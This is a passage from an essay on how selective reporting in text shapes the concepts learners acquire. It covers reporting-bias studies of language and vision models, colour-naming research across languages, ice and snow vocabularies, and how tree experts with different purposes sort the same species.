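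Selection can also magnify existing errors. An exception that makes up a share δ of all cases can make up as much as δ/Z of a record that keeps a share Z of them. Suppose that a vessel is hot half the time and cold half the time, and that two gauges are each wrong once in a thousand readings, independently of each other. Either gauge leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the vessel, so "hot or cold" is very nearly a natural latent. Now suppose an editor keeps only the readings on which the gauges disagree, about one in 500. In those readings, each gauge is right exactly half the time and gives no information about the vessel, so the redundancy error rises from 0.011 bits to a full bit.

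The editor's record does have a natural latent, namely which gauge reads hot. We can learn it from either gauge, and it determines both readings. A learner that made no mistakes would find this variable and miss the temperature.

Even without such an extreme filter, two agents whose predictions differ only slightly may not share natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a LessWrong post, constructs a case in which two distributions are very close by the usual statistical measure, yet the natural latents of one do not carry over to the other. A reader objected that two agents trained on somewhat different datasets might not differ in this contrived way. That seems a fair objection to treating the case as typical, but the case still shows that approximate agreement does not guarantee that natural latents carry over.

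*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, another LessWrong post, proves that if a latent stays natural when the proportions of a mixture of distributions change, it is also approximately natural in each distribution separately. This suggests a practical check, because a corpus is a mixture of genres such as news, fiction and encyclopedias, and writers in each genre select what to include differently. If a latent stays natural when we change the shares of these genres, it is approximately natural in each genre and not merely a product of the mix. The check cannot reveal anything that writers in every genre leave out.

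### What writers leave out

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) measured it using counts of short phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about 15 times as often as "was on time". They also used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. It extracted 934,721 instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, and 1,568 of the claim that a person may have a spleen.

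The filter can be severe. In the United States in 2006 there were 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 aeroplane crashes, even counting every event that damaged a plane. The web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Per crash, planes got about 2,700 times as many mentions as motorcycles.

Counts like these are skewed in the same way as the records of the engineers who log hot gas more often. Someone who learned about the world from such a corpus would greatly overestimate how common murder is, but might still know exactly what murder is. Most of the counts are for whole kinds of event or body part, and changing how often a kind appears need not change what its members have in common.

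But Gordon and Van Durme's explanation of the bias points to a more damaging kind of filter. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they argue that speakers leave out what their listeners can work out for themselves. People say "a man with one leg" or "a blue pencil", but not "a man with two legs" or "a yellow pencil". Whether they mention the colour depends on both the colour and the object, so the filter acts on the two jointly.

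They describe work at Oregon State University on one version of this. Writers who call someone a Canadian citizen seldom add that the person was born in Canada, but they will mention that the person was born in Egypt. Suppose nine citizens in ten are natives, and writers give the birthplace of one native in a hundred and of half the immigrants. Among citizens whose birthplace appears in print, about 85 per cent will be immigrants. A learner that used only stated birthplaces would find a strong connection between being a Canadian citizen and being born abroad, even though most citizens were born in Canada.

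The record also contains clues to the filter. Articles about natives are still there without a birthplace, and a learner that models why writers omit facts can treat the omission as evidence. The Oregon State researchers built a system to learn rules in this way. Gordon and Van Durme point to other traces of unstated knowledge. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. Ordinary text is therefore subject to joint selection, the dangerous kind, but it contains enough indirect evidence that a good learner might undo some of the effect.

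### From counting phrases to language models

*Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) compared how often actions really occur in a person's life with the scores that three language models of the time gave to the corresponding verbs. On a standard measure of divergence, where lower is better, simple phrase counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77 each. The models gave some weight to actions that the counts missed and came closer on blinking and eating, but they exaggerated the frequency of rare events such as dying even more than the text did. These were errors about frequency, and the test did not examine which events the models would classify as dying.

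Shwartz and Choi also tried to use the traces that Gordon and Van Durme identified. Given an event, the models had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects. Adding sentences of the form "this happened, but surprisingly that did not" usually lowered the models' scores, partly because the word "not" had little effect on their choices.

In a third experiment, the models had to fill in a missing colour word in sentences from Wikipedia. The larger BERT model was right 56 per cent of the time, and its typical error was to choose another colour that the object could not have at the same time. These errors don't necessarily show that it failed to keep the colours apart, because it was often not offering colours at all. There were only 11 colours to choose from, yet the correct one ranked about 40th on average among the model's guesses. Further training on 1.17 million similar sentences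 raised its accuracy to 70 per cent and moved the correct colour to an average rank of 1.7, but much of the improvement could have come from learning what sort of word the sentence needed. The test sentences also had a reporting bias of their own, as they included things like a "blue cat".

### The colour of a banana

To measure the error properly, researchers needed a standard that did not come from text. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. They sorted the objects into those with one typical colour, such as carrots, those with a few, such as apples, and those that could be any colour, such as shirts.

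In Google's collection of digitised books, a colour word preceded 5.6 per cent of mentions of single-colour objects, compared with 20.3 per cent for objects that could be any colour. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". For single-colour objects, the most frequent colour in print matched people's judgements only 44 per cent of the time, and the best language model reached 43 per cent. The models' answers generally matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models trained on images as well as text did better, but the bias in the text still affected them.

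Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the same test on much larger models that had also learned from text alone. They asked each question either with no examples or after five worked examples. The figures are the percentage of single-colour objects for which the model's first choice was correct.

| Source of the answer | No examples | Five examples |
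|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts from books | 43.9 | – |
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |

Scale and prompting both helped a great deal. Five examples can hardly have taught the largest PaLM model the colours of nearly 200 objects, so it must already have had most of the information. The examples showed it that the question was what colour bananas are, not which colour word an author is likely to put before "banana". Liu and colleagues examined ten of the model's errors and judged only one, the claim that picnic baskets are red, to be a clear mistake.

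The largest models cannot simply have copied the local word counts. Across the three sizes of PaLM, given five examples, agreement with people rose as the models grew, while agreement with the counts fell slightly. Liu and colleagues note that typical colours may appear in longer passages that counts of two- and three-word phrases miss, and that larger models may just remember these passages better. Either way, the information was somewhere in the text, as we would expect if many kinds of remark contain clues to an object's colour, so that a learner can recover it even when writers rarely state it.

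The error that scale corrected was again one of frequency. A model that calls bananas green is wrong about bananas but may still place the boundary between green and yellow correctly. The test could not detect a misplaced boundary, because it offered a fixed list of 11 colour words and no actual colours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open, for example, whether the models know that "scarlet" covers part of the range of "red".

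### Distinctions missing from captions

Some concepts have fared worse than object colours. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned pictures. They began by explaining why people leave certain things out of captions. Someone who sees a cat to the left of a dog will usually write "a cat and a dog", because adding "left of" would wrongly suggest that the position matters. For similar reasons, people seldom count things, mention what is absent from a picture, or say what happened before or after it.

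The researchers searched several collections of captions for words that express these four kinds of information, then checked samples by hand to estimate how many actually described the picture. In LAION, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web, about 0.1 per cent of captions contained actual spatial descriptions, while 3.2 per cent contained the word "black". The researchers then tested whether models could identify the correct description of a picture. People scored 100 per cent on all four tests.

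| | Share of LAION captions (%) | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (%) | Molmo 7B-D (%) | OpenAI's o1 (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1 | 26.0 | 87.6 | 97.6 | 25.0 |
| Counting | 1.7 | 60.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 | 11.1 |
| Negation | 0.1 | 13.2 | 41.3 | 64.7 | 25.0 |
| Before and after | 0.2 | 59.0 | 80.5 | 97.0 | 50.0 |

OpenCLIP, which learned only from LAION by matching pictures to captions, could barely tell left from right or above from below. It did worse than guessing on negation because it ignored the word "not", so "a chair that is not red" matched a red chair. The model has no usable boundary between "left of" and "right of", or between "red" and "not red", which goes beyond misjudging how often things happen. The boundary is missing rather than moved, as the mathematics predicts for something that hardly anyone reports.

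The redundancy condition helps explain why. A model of this kind learns what a picture and its caption have in common. The picture shows that the cat is on the left, but the caption "a cat and a dog" does not, so the two don't each determine the spatial relation on their own. The most natural variable linking such pictures and captions leaves out left and right. Kamath and colleagues add that some concepts are easier to learn from scattered examples. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, while a scene before a game looks nothing like one before an exam.

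Scale helped much less here than it did with bananas. The researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models with different numbers of parameters and amounts of training data. More computation did not improve spatial or temporal performance, and it improved negation only very slightly. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. Adding captions translated from other languages raised the negation score from 11.5 to 15.5 per cent but did not help overall, which suggests that speakers of many languages leave out the same things.

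Changing what people wrote had a larger effect. Kamath and colleagues asked people to caption 100 pictures under different instructions. With the instructions from an older dataset, only 2 captions contained a real negation and 2 a temporal description. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those counts rose to 52 and 44. Longer captions alone did not have this effect, because people mostly wrote more of what they would have written anyway.

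The captioners could supply these distinctions as soon as someone asked, so they already had the concepts. Their usual purposes had affected what they mentioned, not how they divided up the scene. This is good evidence for salience filtering in these four kinds of information.

Reporting bias may not explain all of the models' failures. Models that did better differed from OpenCLIP in their design and training methods as well as their data, and the companies behind the best ones have not disclosed what they trained on. In the most direct test, the researchers trained one model further on about 26,000 examples. Its counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent when 39 per cent of the examples involved counting, and to 50.7 per cent when 6.9 per cent of an equally large set did. The set with more counting examples helped more, as reporting bias would predict, but the difference was small.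 All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are better evidence of the kind of error that a filter produces than of what current systems can do.

### Frequency errors that look like boundary errors

Word frequency can also influence judgements about the boundaries of concepts. "She sprinted" entails "she ran" only if the concept of running covers every case of sprinting. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on such judgements. The models tended to be right when word frequencies pointed towards the correct answer, and were more likely to be wrong when that cue was weak or misleading. Further training on inference examples made them depend on frequency more. The pattern across all the answers suggests that the models were using frequency as a shortcut, rather than drawing the boundaries of these concepts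 in unusual places, as the wrong answers alone might imply.

Words for probability are the clearest candidate for a displaced boundary. "Unlikely", "probable" and similar words divide a line from impossible to certain, much as two categories divided the scale of firmness. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), language models reproduce the structure of people's judgements about these words but do not match the probabilities that people attach to them. The models consistently extend "unlikely" to higher probabilities than people do. If a medical assistant built on such a model calls a side effect unlikely, patients may therefore feel safer than the model's estimate justifies. Positive words such as "likely" show a smaller bias in the same direction.

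Better prompting did not fix this. Asking the models to explain their answers made each model's answers more consistent with each other but no closer to people's, and some moved further away. In the colour test, by contrast, a few examples were enough to bring out knowledge the model already had. The models did not need to be very large to acquire the structure of these judgements, and the paper concludes that this structure comes from how people use probability words in the training text.

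Even here, a displaced boundary does not show that a difference in goals displaced it. Probability is a continuous scale covered by few words, and under those conditions frequency alone can move a boundary. If people write about some probabilities much more often than others, a model's "unlikely" could cover a different range from its readers' just because the model learned from a different selection of cases.

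## Colour terms and words for snow: how frequency of use moves category boundaries

*The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* points out that colours shade into one another and that each language covers them with a modest number of words. Under these conditions, frequency alone can move a boundary. Researchers also have unusually good data on colour. For the World Color Survey, fieldworkers visited 110 small non-industrial language communities and asked about 25 speakers in each to name every chip in a standard set of 330 colour chips. The languages divide the chips in similar but not identical ways. Researchers disagree about how much of this pattern comes from human colour vision and how much from what people need to talk about.

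### Warm colours and cool colours

Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, proposed that languages are most precise about the colours that people find most useful. They measured precision with an imaginary guessing game. A speaker sees a chip c and says a word w, and a listener has to work out which of 80 chips the speaker saw. The listener's average surprisal for that chip, in bits, is

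S(c) = Σ_w P(w | c) log₂ [1 / P(c | w)],

where P(w | c) is the share of speakers who call the chip w, and P(c | w) is the probability that an ideal listener gives to the right chip after hearing w. If everyone used one word for the same four chips, and all chips were equally likely, the surprisal for each of the four would be 2 bits. For a word that covered 16 chips it would be 4 bits. Low surprisal therefore means that speakers agree on a word and that the word covers few chips.

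Across all 110 languages, surprisal was lower for warm colours (reds, oranges and yellows) than for cool ones (blues and greens). MIT News reported that warm and cool colours take up similar amounts of the chart, but most languages divide the warm part among more words.

Gibson and colleagues used 20,000 photographs in which observers had marked the main object to test whether people have more reason to mention warm colours. The objects were more often warm-coloured, and the backgrounds were typically blue or green. The more a colour tended to appear in objects rather than backgrounds, the lower its surprisal, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.57 in the three languages the researchers tested themselves. This supports their proposal if people talk about objects more than about backgrounds, which seems likely.

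Those three languages were English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', the language of about 6,000 people who farm, hunt and forage in lowland Bolivia. Average surprisal was 3.80 bits in English, 3.86 in Spanish and 4.88 in Tsimane'. On average, someone who hears an English colour word is about as uncertain which chip the speaker means as if there were 14 equally likely chips, compared with 29 for a Tsimane' word.

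In another task, participants named, one after the other, two objects that differed only in colour, such as a green and a yellow banana or a red and a yellow cup. Tsimane' speakers used colour words much less than English speakers, but used them more for manufactured objects than for fruit and vegetables. Gibson and colleagues suggest that industry makes colour more useful by producing many objects that people can tell apart only by colour.

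"Useful" has two meanings here. Speakers may refer to red more often than to blue, which changes the source distribution p(x). Or they may care more about colour in general than other groups do, which makes every colour error matter more by the same factor. If the number of words is fixed, this factor doesn't change where the best boundaries fall, but it does give people a reason to add words or agree on them more closely. The Tsimane' results fit this second meaning. Tsimane' speakers agreed less on colour names than English and Spanish speakers did, but their most common name for each chip divided the chart in much the same way.

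The link between objects and warm colours could also have arisen in the opposite direction. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that important natural objects may have acquired warm colours because those colours stand out to primates. Fruit that attracts a primate's attention, for example, gets its seeds spread.

### What clustering alone reproduces

Zaslavsky and colleagues suspected that the structure of colour vision could explain both patterns. For each language, they built an artificial vocabulary with the same number of words using k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of categories and searches for the grouping with the smallest squared distances between points and their category centres. They applied it to the 80 chips in a perceptual colour space and gave every chip equal weight, so communicative need played no part.

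The artificial vocabularies were also more precise about warm colours. When the researchers weighted each colour by how often it appeared in photographed objects, average surprisal in the artificial vocabularies correlated with average surprisal in the real ones at 0.73. One plausible reason is that people see finer differences among warm colours. According to *Do we feel colours?*, a review of research on colour and emotion, two warm samples can be physically closer than two cool ones and still look different. A category of a given perceptual width would then cover less of the warm range.

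The photographs have a similar problem. Colours common in objects also tend to be far from grey (correlation 0.49), so people may pick out the objects partly because their colours are striking.

Clustering did not reproduce everything. When all chips had equal weight, light colours had fairly low surprisal in real languages but high surprisal in the artificial ones. Zaslavsky and colleagues therefore looked for signs of need that perception could not explain. Their method starts from the fact that a vocabulary conveys most information if speakers mostly refer to the colours it names precisely. The pattern of need that makes the most of a given vocabulary satisfies

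−log p(c) = S(c) + constant,

so a plot of −log p(c) against surprisal should be a straight line with a slope of 1.

The researchers tested two candidate patterns of need against the real naming data. The first was the pattern that would best suit the artificial vocabularies, so it came from perception alone. Its correlation with the surprisal of real languages was only 0.32, though it should have fitted well if real vocabularies reflected nothing but perceptual distance. The second was how often each colour appeared in the photographed objects. Its correlation was 0.83, with a slope close to 1, even though nobody had used naming data to compile the photographs.

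This supports Gibson and colleagues' conclusion but not their argument for it. Under the pattern of need that best fits real vocabularies, the difference in surprisal between warm and cool colours disappears, and the two most needed colours are roughly white and black. The warm–cool difference is therefore weak evidence for need, and the overall fit between surprisal and the colours of objects is better evidence.

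Zaslavsky and colleagues also distinguish how often a colour appears in the world from how often people need to communicate it. The green of a forest can fill someone's view without anyone needing to mention it. The researchers suggest that our eyes may have adapted to how often colours appear, and our languages to how often we need to communicate them. So the p(x) relevant to a vocabulary already reflects what people find worth mentioning, just as a corpus does.

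### Working back from best examples to needs

Both studies used a single pattern of need for all languages. Twomey and colleagues estimated a separate pattern for each of 130 languages, drawn from the World Color Survey and an older survey of 20 languages. They used data from a second task in these surveys, in which speakers chose the best example of each colour word, such as the reddest red.

Their main assumption is that the best example is the category's prototype as defined earlier, the average of its members weighted by how often people refer to them. The line of soft and firm ground shows how we can infer need from prototypes. Suppose we know only that the two prototypes are at 0.412 and 0.824. The boundary must be halfway between them, at 0.618. If all patches below the boundary came up equally often, their average would be 0.309. Since the prototype is at 0.412, the firmer patches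 in that category must come up more often than the softer ones.

Many patterns of need would produce the same prototypes. The researchers' algorithm picks the most even one, so that it infers no more variation in need than the prototypes require. They also assume that speakers use each basic colour word about equally often, though they report that the estimates change little if some words are up to 1.5 times as common as others.

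They then used these needs to predict how each language would divide the chips, using the same measure of perceptual distance for every language. The naming task provided an independent check because they had not used it to make the estimates.

Averaged over all the languages, the estimated need was up to 36 times as great for some colours as for others. Bright yellows and reds ranked high, and browns and blue-green pastels ranked low. Replacing equal needs with the estimated ones moved the predicted best examples by a median of two chips, a difference that is easy to see. Predictions of the full colour maps improved significantly in 84 per cent of the 110 languages with suitable naming data. They changed little in another 15 per cent and got worse in one language, Huave in Mexico.

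The improvement came partly from needs that languages share and partly from needs particular to each language. The typical language differed from the worldwide average by nearly as much as that average differed from equal needs (9.9 and 11.2 on the same perceptual scale). White and medium blues carry more weight than average in Waorani, spoken in Ecuador, as do pinks and medium reds in Martu-Wangka, spoken in Australia. Earlier researchers had found that Waorani's colour words fit the shape of perceptual space poorly, but the model accounts for them well once it includes the language's own needs.

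The comparison with equal needs may make the model look somewhat better than it is. The estimated needs come from each language's own best examples, and the locations of these examples would help predict a category's extent whatever the reason for them. The estimates also agree with evidence from outside the surveys, which is more telling. They are higher for the colours of ripe fruit that primates eat than for those of unripe fruit. They also correlate weakly, at 0.3, with the colours of photographed objects, but only for colours of medium lightness.

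Needs were 8.4 per cent more similar between languages whose speakers live in the same type of ecological region, and 2.9 per cent less similar with each tenfold increase in distance. Belonging to the same language family had no detectable effect. This suggests that speakers' surroundings matter a little, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

These checks still don't separate frequency of use from the seriousness of errors, since the colours of ripe fruit could rank high just because picking unripe fruit is a nuisance.

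### One word for ice and snow

Researchers have measured need more directly for words about snow. The anthropologist Franz Boas observed that some Arctic languages have unrelated words for snow on the ground (*aput*) and falling snow (*qana*), and he attributed such differences partly to "the chief interests of a people". Popular accounts later exaggerated the number of snow words so much that many linguists began to avoid the subject.

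Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016), in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment*, tested the same idea by starting with warm places. If people there seldom need to mention ice or snow, their languages should more often use one word for both. Only a few languages are spoken near the poles, but this prediction can be tested on languages from all over the world.

The researchers left out languages that had no word for ice or no word for snow. These languages tend to be spoken in warmer places, but like the islanders who have never seen snow, they give no evidence of where a boundary falls. Data on the remaining languages came from a survey of dictionaries and other reference works in a university library, which the researchers designed to cover many language families, and from a larger set of online word lists. They allowed for family relationships between languages when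 estimating the effect of temperature.

| | Library survey | Online word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Languages with words for both ice and snow | 50 | 166 |
| Languages that use the same word for both | 13 | 21 |
| Probability of a single word at 8.7 °C | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a single word at 21.8 °C | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The two temperatures are yearly averages for the locations the researchers assigned to English and to Nahuatl, a Mexican language with a single word for snow and ice. All the languages with a single word came from warm regions, but languages with separate words were common in both warm and cold regions. A warm climate therefore makes a single word more likely but not inevitable. Contact between languages may explain part of this. Kâte, from a warm region, seems to keep the distinction by borrowing from a colonial language, though Hindi uses one word despite a history of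 colonial rule.

Languages in warm places might have broader categories for everything, not just for snow and ice. To check, the researchers examined 935 pairs of meanings that at least ten languages merge. Only "man" with "male animal" and "air" with "wind" had a more statistically significant tendency to merge in warm places than "snow" with "ice".

Regier and colleagues used Twitter messages from 2009 to 2013 to check whether people talk about snow more in colder climates. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had suggested that Arctic hunters might treat snow as a constant background, much as people who spend their lives on a beach have only one word for sand. Across 18 languages, "ice" and "snow" made up a larger share of words where the climate was colder. The same was true of English-language messages from 25 urban areas in the United States, where differences between languages could not have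 been the cause.

These results concern how finely languages divide the same things. Tohono O'odham, spoken in southern Arizona, has one category, *gew*, for exactly what English divides into ice and snow. Both English categories fit entirely within *gew*. This resembles the earlier case in which a cluster became too rare to keep its own category.

Need can also move the boundary between colour words. If two languages each cover a range of hues with two words, and speakers of one mention the high end more often, their boundary shifts upwards, as the boundary between soft and firm ground did. Their lower category then partly overlaps the other language's upper category, so merging categories cannot turn either vocabulary into the other.

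### Boundaries that move while goals stay the same

In the colour model, an error of a given perceptual size is equally serious for every community, and interests affect only how often each colour comes up. Two communities with the same needs and the same number of words would have the same best boundaries. So crossing boundaries may not be a mark of goal-relativity, although they seemed to be at first.

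So the strict form of salience filtering fails for colour words, as we would expect from the earlier calculation. A weaker form, in which interests change frequencies and those changes move the boundaries, explains the colour evidence without assuming any difference in goals.

This result may not extend to other kinds of word. Malt (2014) contrasts colour, where the input seems to have no breaks, with walking and running, where naming in different languages follows a change in how the body moves. Names for body parts similarly tend to follow the divisions between the body's segments. Such gaps should hold a boundary in place, as the gap between the two clusters did. Colour is close to an ideal case for moving boundaries, so it is a poor guide to words such as "fish".

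The colour evidence is also less direct because researchers don't know how often speakers need to refer to each colour. Twomey and colleagues inferred these needs from the best examples of colour terms, and the photographs only stand in for conversation. Counting what people say has its own difficulties, as research on family terms shows. Le, Lindeman and Alhama (2025), in *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*, estimated needs separately for English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese by searching collections of text for phrases such as "my mother". In English, "my brother" can mean an older or a younger brother, so the researchers divided such counts equally between the two. Vietnamese has separate words for them, so the text shows which one the writer meant.

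Word counts are therefore least useful for measuring need when a language uses one word for two things, which is also when we most want to know whether low need caused the merger. Regier and colleagues avoided this problem by counting mentions of ice and snow together and comparing the totals across places.

### Names and judgements of similarity

All this evidence is about words, so perhaps people everywhere have the same concepts and need affects only how they label them. The best evidence for this objection comes from *The Relation of Similarity to Naming*, which compared Chinese and English speakers' names for sixty common containers, such as bottles and jars, with their judgements of how similar the containers were. The boundaries between names fell in different places in the two languages, but the speakers' judgements of similarity largely agreed. The study takes similarity to underlie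 how people recognise an object, and treats recognition as separate from choosing a name.

Further research on containers by Malt, Sloman and colleagues in 1999 supported this view. They found that containers that clustered together by overall similarity tended to share a name within each language, while some containers fell outside the clusters. This makes sense if real gaps between objects constrain names, and languages have more freedom in naming objects that fall between clusters.

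In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) tested whether one set of similarities between containers could explain how two languages name them. They based the similarities on how 65 Dutch speakers sorted pictures of 192 containers into piles, and assumed that they also held for French speakers. In both languages, the names came close to the best possible balance between accuracy and complexity. Each vocabulary was also more efficient than all 10,000 scrambled versions of it that the researchers made.

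How often people need to mention each container contributed little to this result. The researchers had fitted their estimate of this need to the container names, but when they assumed it was equal for every container, the results were similar, with a somewhat worse fit. The model also predicted nearly the same categories for both languages, including the French distinction between *bouteille* and *flacon*, which Dutch does not make in the same way. Such differences between the languages may be accidents of their history.

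Bilingualism also moves category boundaries. Bilingual speakers' Dutch and French names were more alike than those of monolingual speakers. This may be because similar vocabularies are easier to maintain together, although the estimated benefit was only 0.16 per cent. If names can change for reasons unrelated to anyone's interests, a difference in names is weak evidence of a difference in concepts.

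But agreement about similarity does not show that people have the same concepts either, because similarity comes in degrees and a concept needs a boundary. Two peoples could agree about how alike any two containers are and still disagree about which ones to treat as the same kind of thing.

Similarity judgements also depend partly on language. Khetarpal, Majid and colleagues (2010), in *Similarity judgments reflect both language and cross-language tendencies*, found the influence of both people's own language and tendencies shared across languages in two domains of meaning. For colour, the review *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* describes a comparison of English with Tarahumara, a language of Mexico, and concludes that having separate words for two colours makes them seem less similar. If so, need could affect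 similarity judgements indirectly, by changing the words. However, the review also connects such effects with verbal coding, the use of words to keep track of what one has seen. People may silently name the colours during the task, in which case their judgements would again partly measure vocabulary.

Experiments on communication have the same limitation. Brown and Lindsey (2023), in *The color communication game*, had 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers play a real version of the guessing game. One person named a colour sample, and the other chose the sample they thought their partner meant. The researchers compared the samples with the choices, leaving the names out of the analysis, and still found that people understood colours in categories. But every choice was a response to a colour name, so the experiment shows how people understand colour words, not how they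 would group colours without them.

The objection therefore has some force for people, because we have good evidence that need affects the boundaries of colour words, but much less that it affects how people group colours without using words. The objection has less force for a model that learns from text alone, because its training data contains the writers' words and not their private judgements of similarity.

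## People with different purposes sorting the same things

Sorting trees avoids the problem that colour words raise. A landscaper and a botanist both call a sugar maple a sugar maple, so if they group it differently, the name does not explain the difference. If they also use trees for different purposes, comparing their groups is a fairly direct test of goal-relativity.

### Three kinds of tree expert

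In 1997, Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran published a comparison of how three kinds of tree expert sort the same trees. *Tall is typical* (Lynch, Coley and Medin, 2000) describes the method. The 24 experts all came from the Chicago area. Five were taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education. Nine were landscapers, who choose trees to suit particular settings, and ten were park maintenance workers, who plant, prune and treat trees and remove dead ones. Each expert received cards with the names of 48 species and was asked to "put together the trees that go together by nature" in as many groups as they liked. They then combined these groups into larger ones, divided the original groups into smaller ones, and explained their choices at each stage.

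Most of the experts' groups followed biological kinds. The taxonomists made no groups based on practical purpose, and their sorting correlated at 0.97 with scientific classification. The landscapers made the most purpose-based groups, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main purpose-based group was "weed trees", which tend to grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep.

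"Weed tree" crosses the biological categories. Experts put the box elder, which is a maple, in a weed group 13 times, but never the sugar maple. They put the Siberian elm in one 11 times and the American elm once. The tree they put there most often, the tree of heaven, is neither a maple nor an elm. Merging whole genera therefore can't produce "weed tree", and merging the weed trees with another group can't produce "maple". The experts formed weed groups even though they were told to sort "by nature", which probably discouraged practical groups.

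### Reasoning about a disease

*Concepts Do More Than Categorize* (Solomon, Medin and Lynch, 1999) reports that the landscapers switched from their practical groups to biological ones when they had to infer whether trees shared a biological property. Solomon and colleagues suspect that the landscapers would have used their practical groups to answer a question about landscaping. The researchers might have asked, for example, whether a red oak would shade a house that a sugar maple shades.

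So the landscapers had gained a second classification from their purposes without losing the first. The same people did both tasks, so differences in experience cannot explain the switch.

Experience is harder to rule out as an explanation of differences *between* the groups. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes a task about two newly discovered tree diseases. In one problem, one disease affected the eastern white pine and the weeping willow, and the other affected the white birch and the river birch. The experts had to say which disease would affect more of the other kinds of tree. The pine and the willow are less alike than the two birches, so a disease that attacks both seems more likely to attack trees in general.

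| | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based groups when sorting | None | The most of any group | Mainly weed trees |
| Chose the disease of the less similar pair (%) | 86 | 71 | 27 |

The maintenance workers chose the less similar pair significantly less often than chance. In this problem, almost all of them picked the birches, often because birches catch diseases easily and are widely planted, which would give the disease more chances to spread.

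This answer does not require an unusual concept of a birch. Many taxonomists and some landscapers reasoned from the variety of the infected trees, while the maintenance workers thought about how the disease would travel. Most maintenance workers did use biological groups in other problems. If one disease affected the silver maple and another the Kentucky coffee tree, for instance, a worker might choose the maple's disease because "the maple family is bigger". The groups of experts therefore differed mainly in which knowledge they used to reason about disease, and we can learn little from that difference about where they drew boundaries.

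The high scores for taxonomists and landscapers may also depend on the details of the task. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) gave the same three types of expert three reasoning tasks. When asked which disease was more likely to affect *all* trees, the experts generally did not favour the less similar pair.

### Separating purpose from experience

People's jobs affect both what they want from trees and what they see of them. The experts all sorted cards with the same 48 names, but they had different work experience. A maintenance worker, for example, has probably cleared away many more broken branches than a taxonomist. The experts therefore had different data under the stricter definition, which counts only the cases a person attends to and has to deal with.

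Coley and colleagues checked one rival explanation by comparing experts with and without a college degree. They found no reliable difference in how often the two groups chose the less similar pair. They suggest that how people learn may matter more, since taxonomists and landscapers probably learn more about trees through formal study, and maintenance workers more on the job.

A comparison with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala fits this suggestion. University of Michigan students chose the more varied pair in 96 per cent of similar problems about mammals, while Itzaj participants chose it in 35 per cent. The Itzaj did understand the value of a varied sample. When asked how to check several bags of corn before buying them, they preferred to see one cob from each of two bags rather than two from the same bag. But for diseases they reasoned about the animals' ecology. One woman said that rats and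 mice are close companions and could pass on a disease directly, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to infect them. The Itzaj and the Chicago maintenance workers differ in culture and in the species they know, but both learned about living things largely through direct contact. This could have given them similar practical concerns, similar evidence or both.

Solomon and colleagues describe an experiment by Brian Ross that controls experience better. Participants diagnosed invented diseases from sets of symptoms and then chose treatments. Only some symptoms mattered for the choice of treatment. When participants later diagnosed the diseases again, they were more accurate with the symptoms that had mattered for treatment. They also thought of these symptoms sooner when they heard the disease's name, and judged them more frequent.

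Each participant had seen both kinds of symptom in the same cases, so a difference in past exposure is unlikely to explain the result. Choosing treatments made some features of a disease count for more, which is goal-relativity as defined earlier. But the experimenter had decided what the diseases were, so the result shows that a purpose can change how much a feature counts, but not that it moves a boundary.

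People's judgements of frequency make it harder to separate the effects of data from the effects of goals. If the relevant symptoms were in fact no more common than the others, then using them made them *seem* more common. Researchers who estimated the source distribution by asking people how often things occur would then mistake an effect of purpose for an effect of frequency.

### Things to take from a burning house

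Some categories exist only because someone has a goal. In 1983 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied what he called *ad hoc categories*, such as things to take from a burning house or things that could fall on your head. A child, a dog, a passport and a box of photographs all belong to the first category but have little else in common.

People still judge some members of these categories to be better examples than others, as they do for birds or furniture. In further work published in 1985, Barsalou found that the best examples of ordinary categories tended to be those most like the other members, while the best examples of categories made for a purpose were those that served the purpose best. A down jacket is an excellent example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is extremely warm, even if most of the others are less warm. Barsalou suggested that people often arrive at such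 ideals while planning, before they have met any examples.

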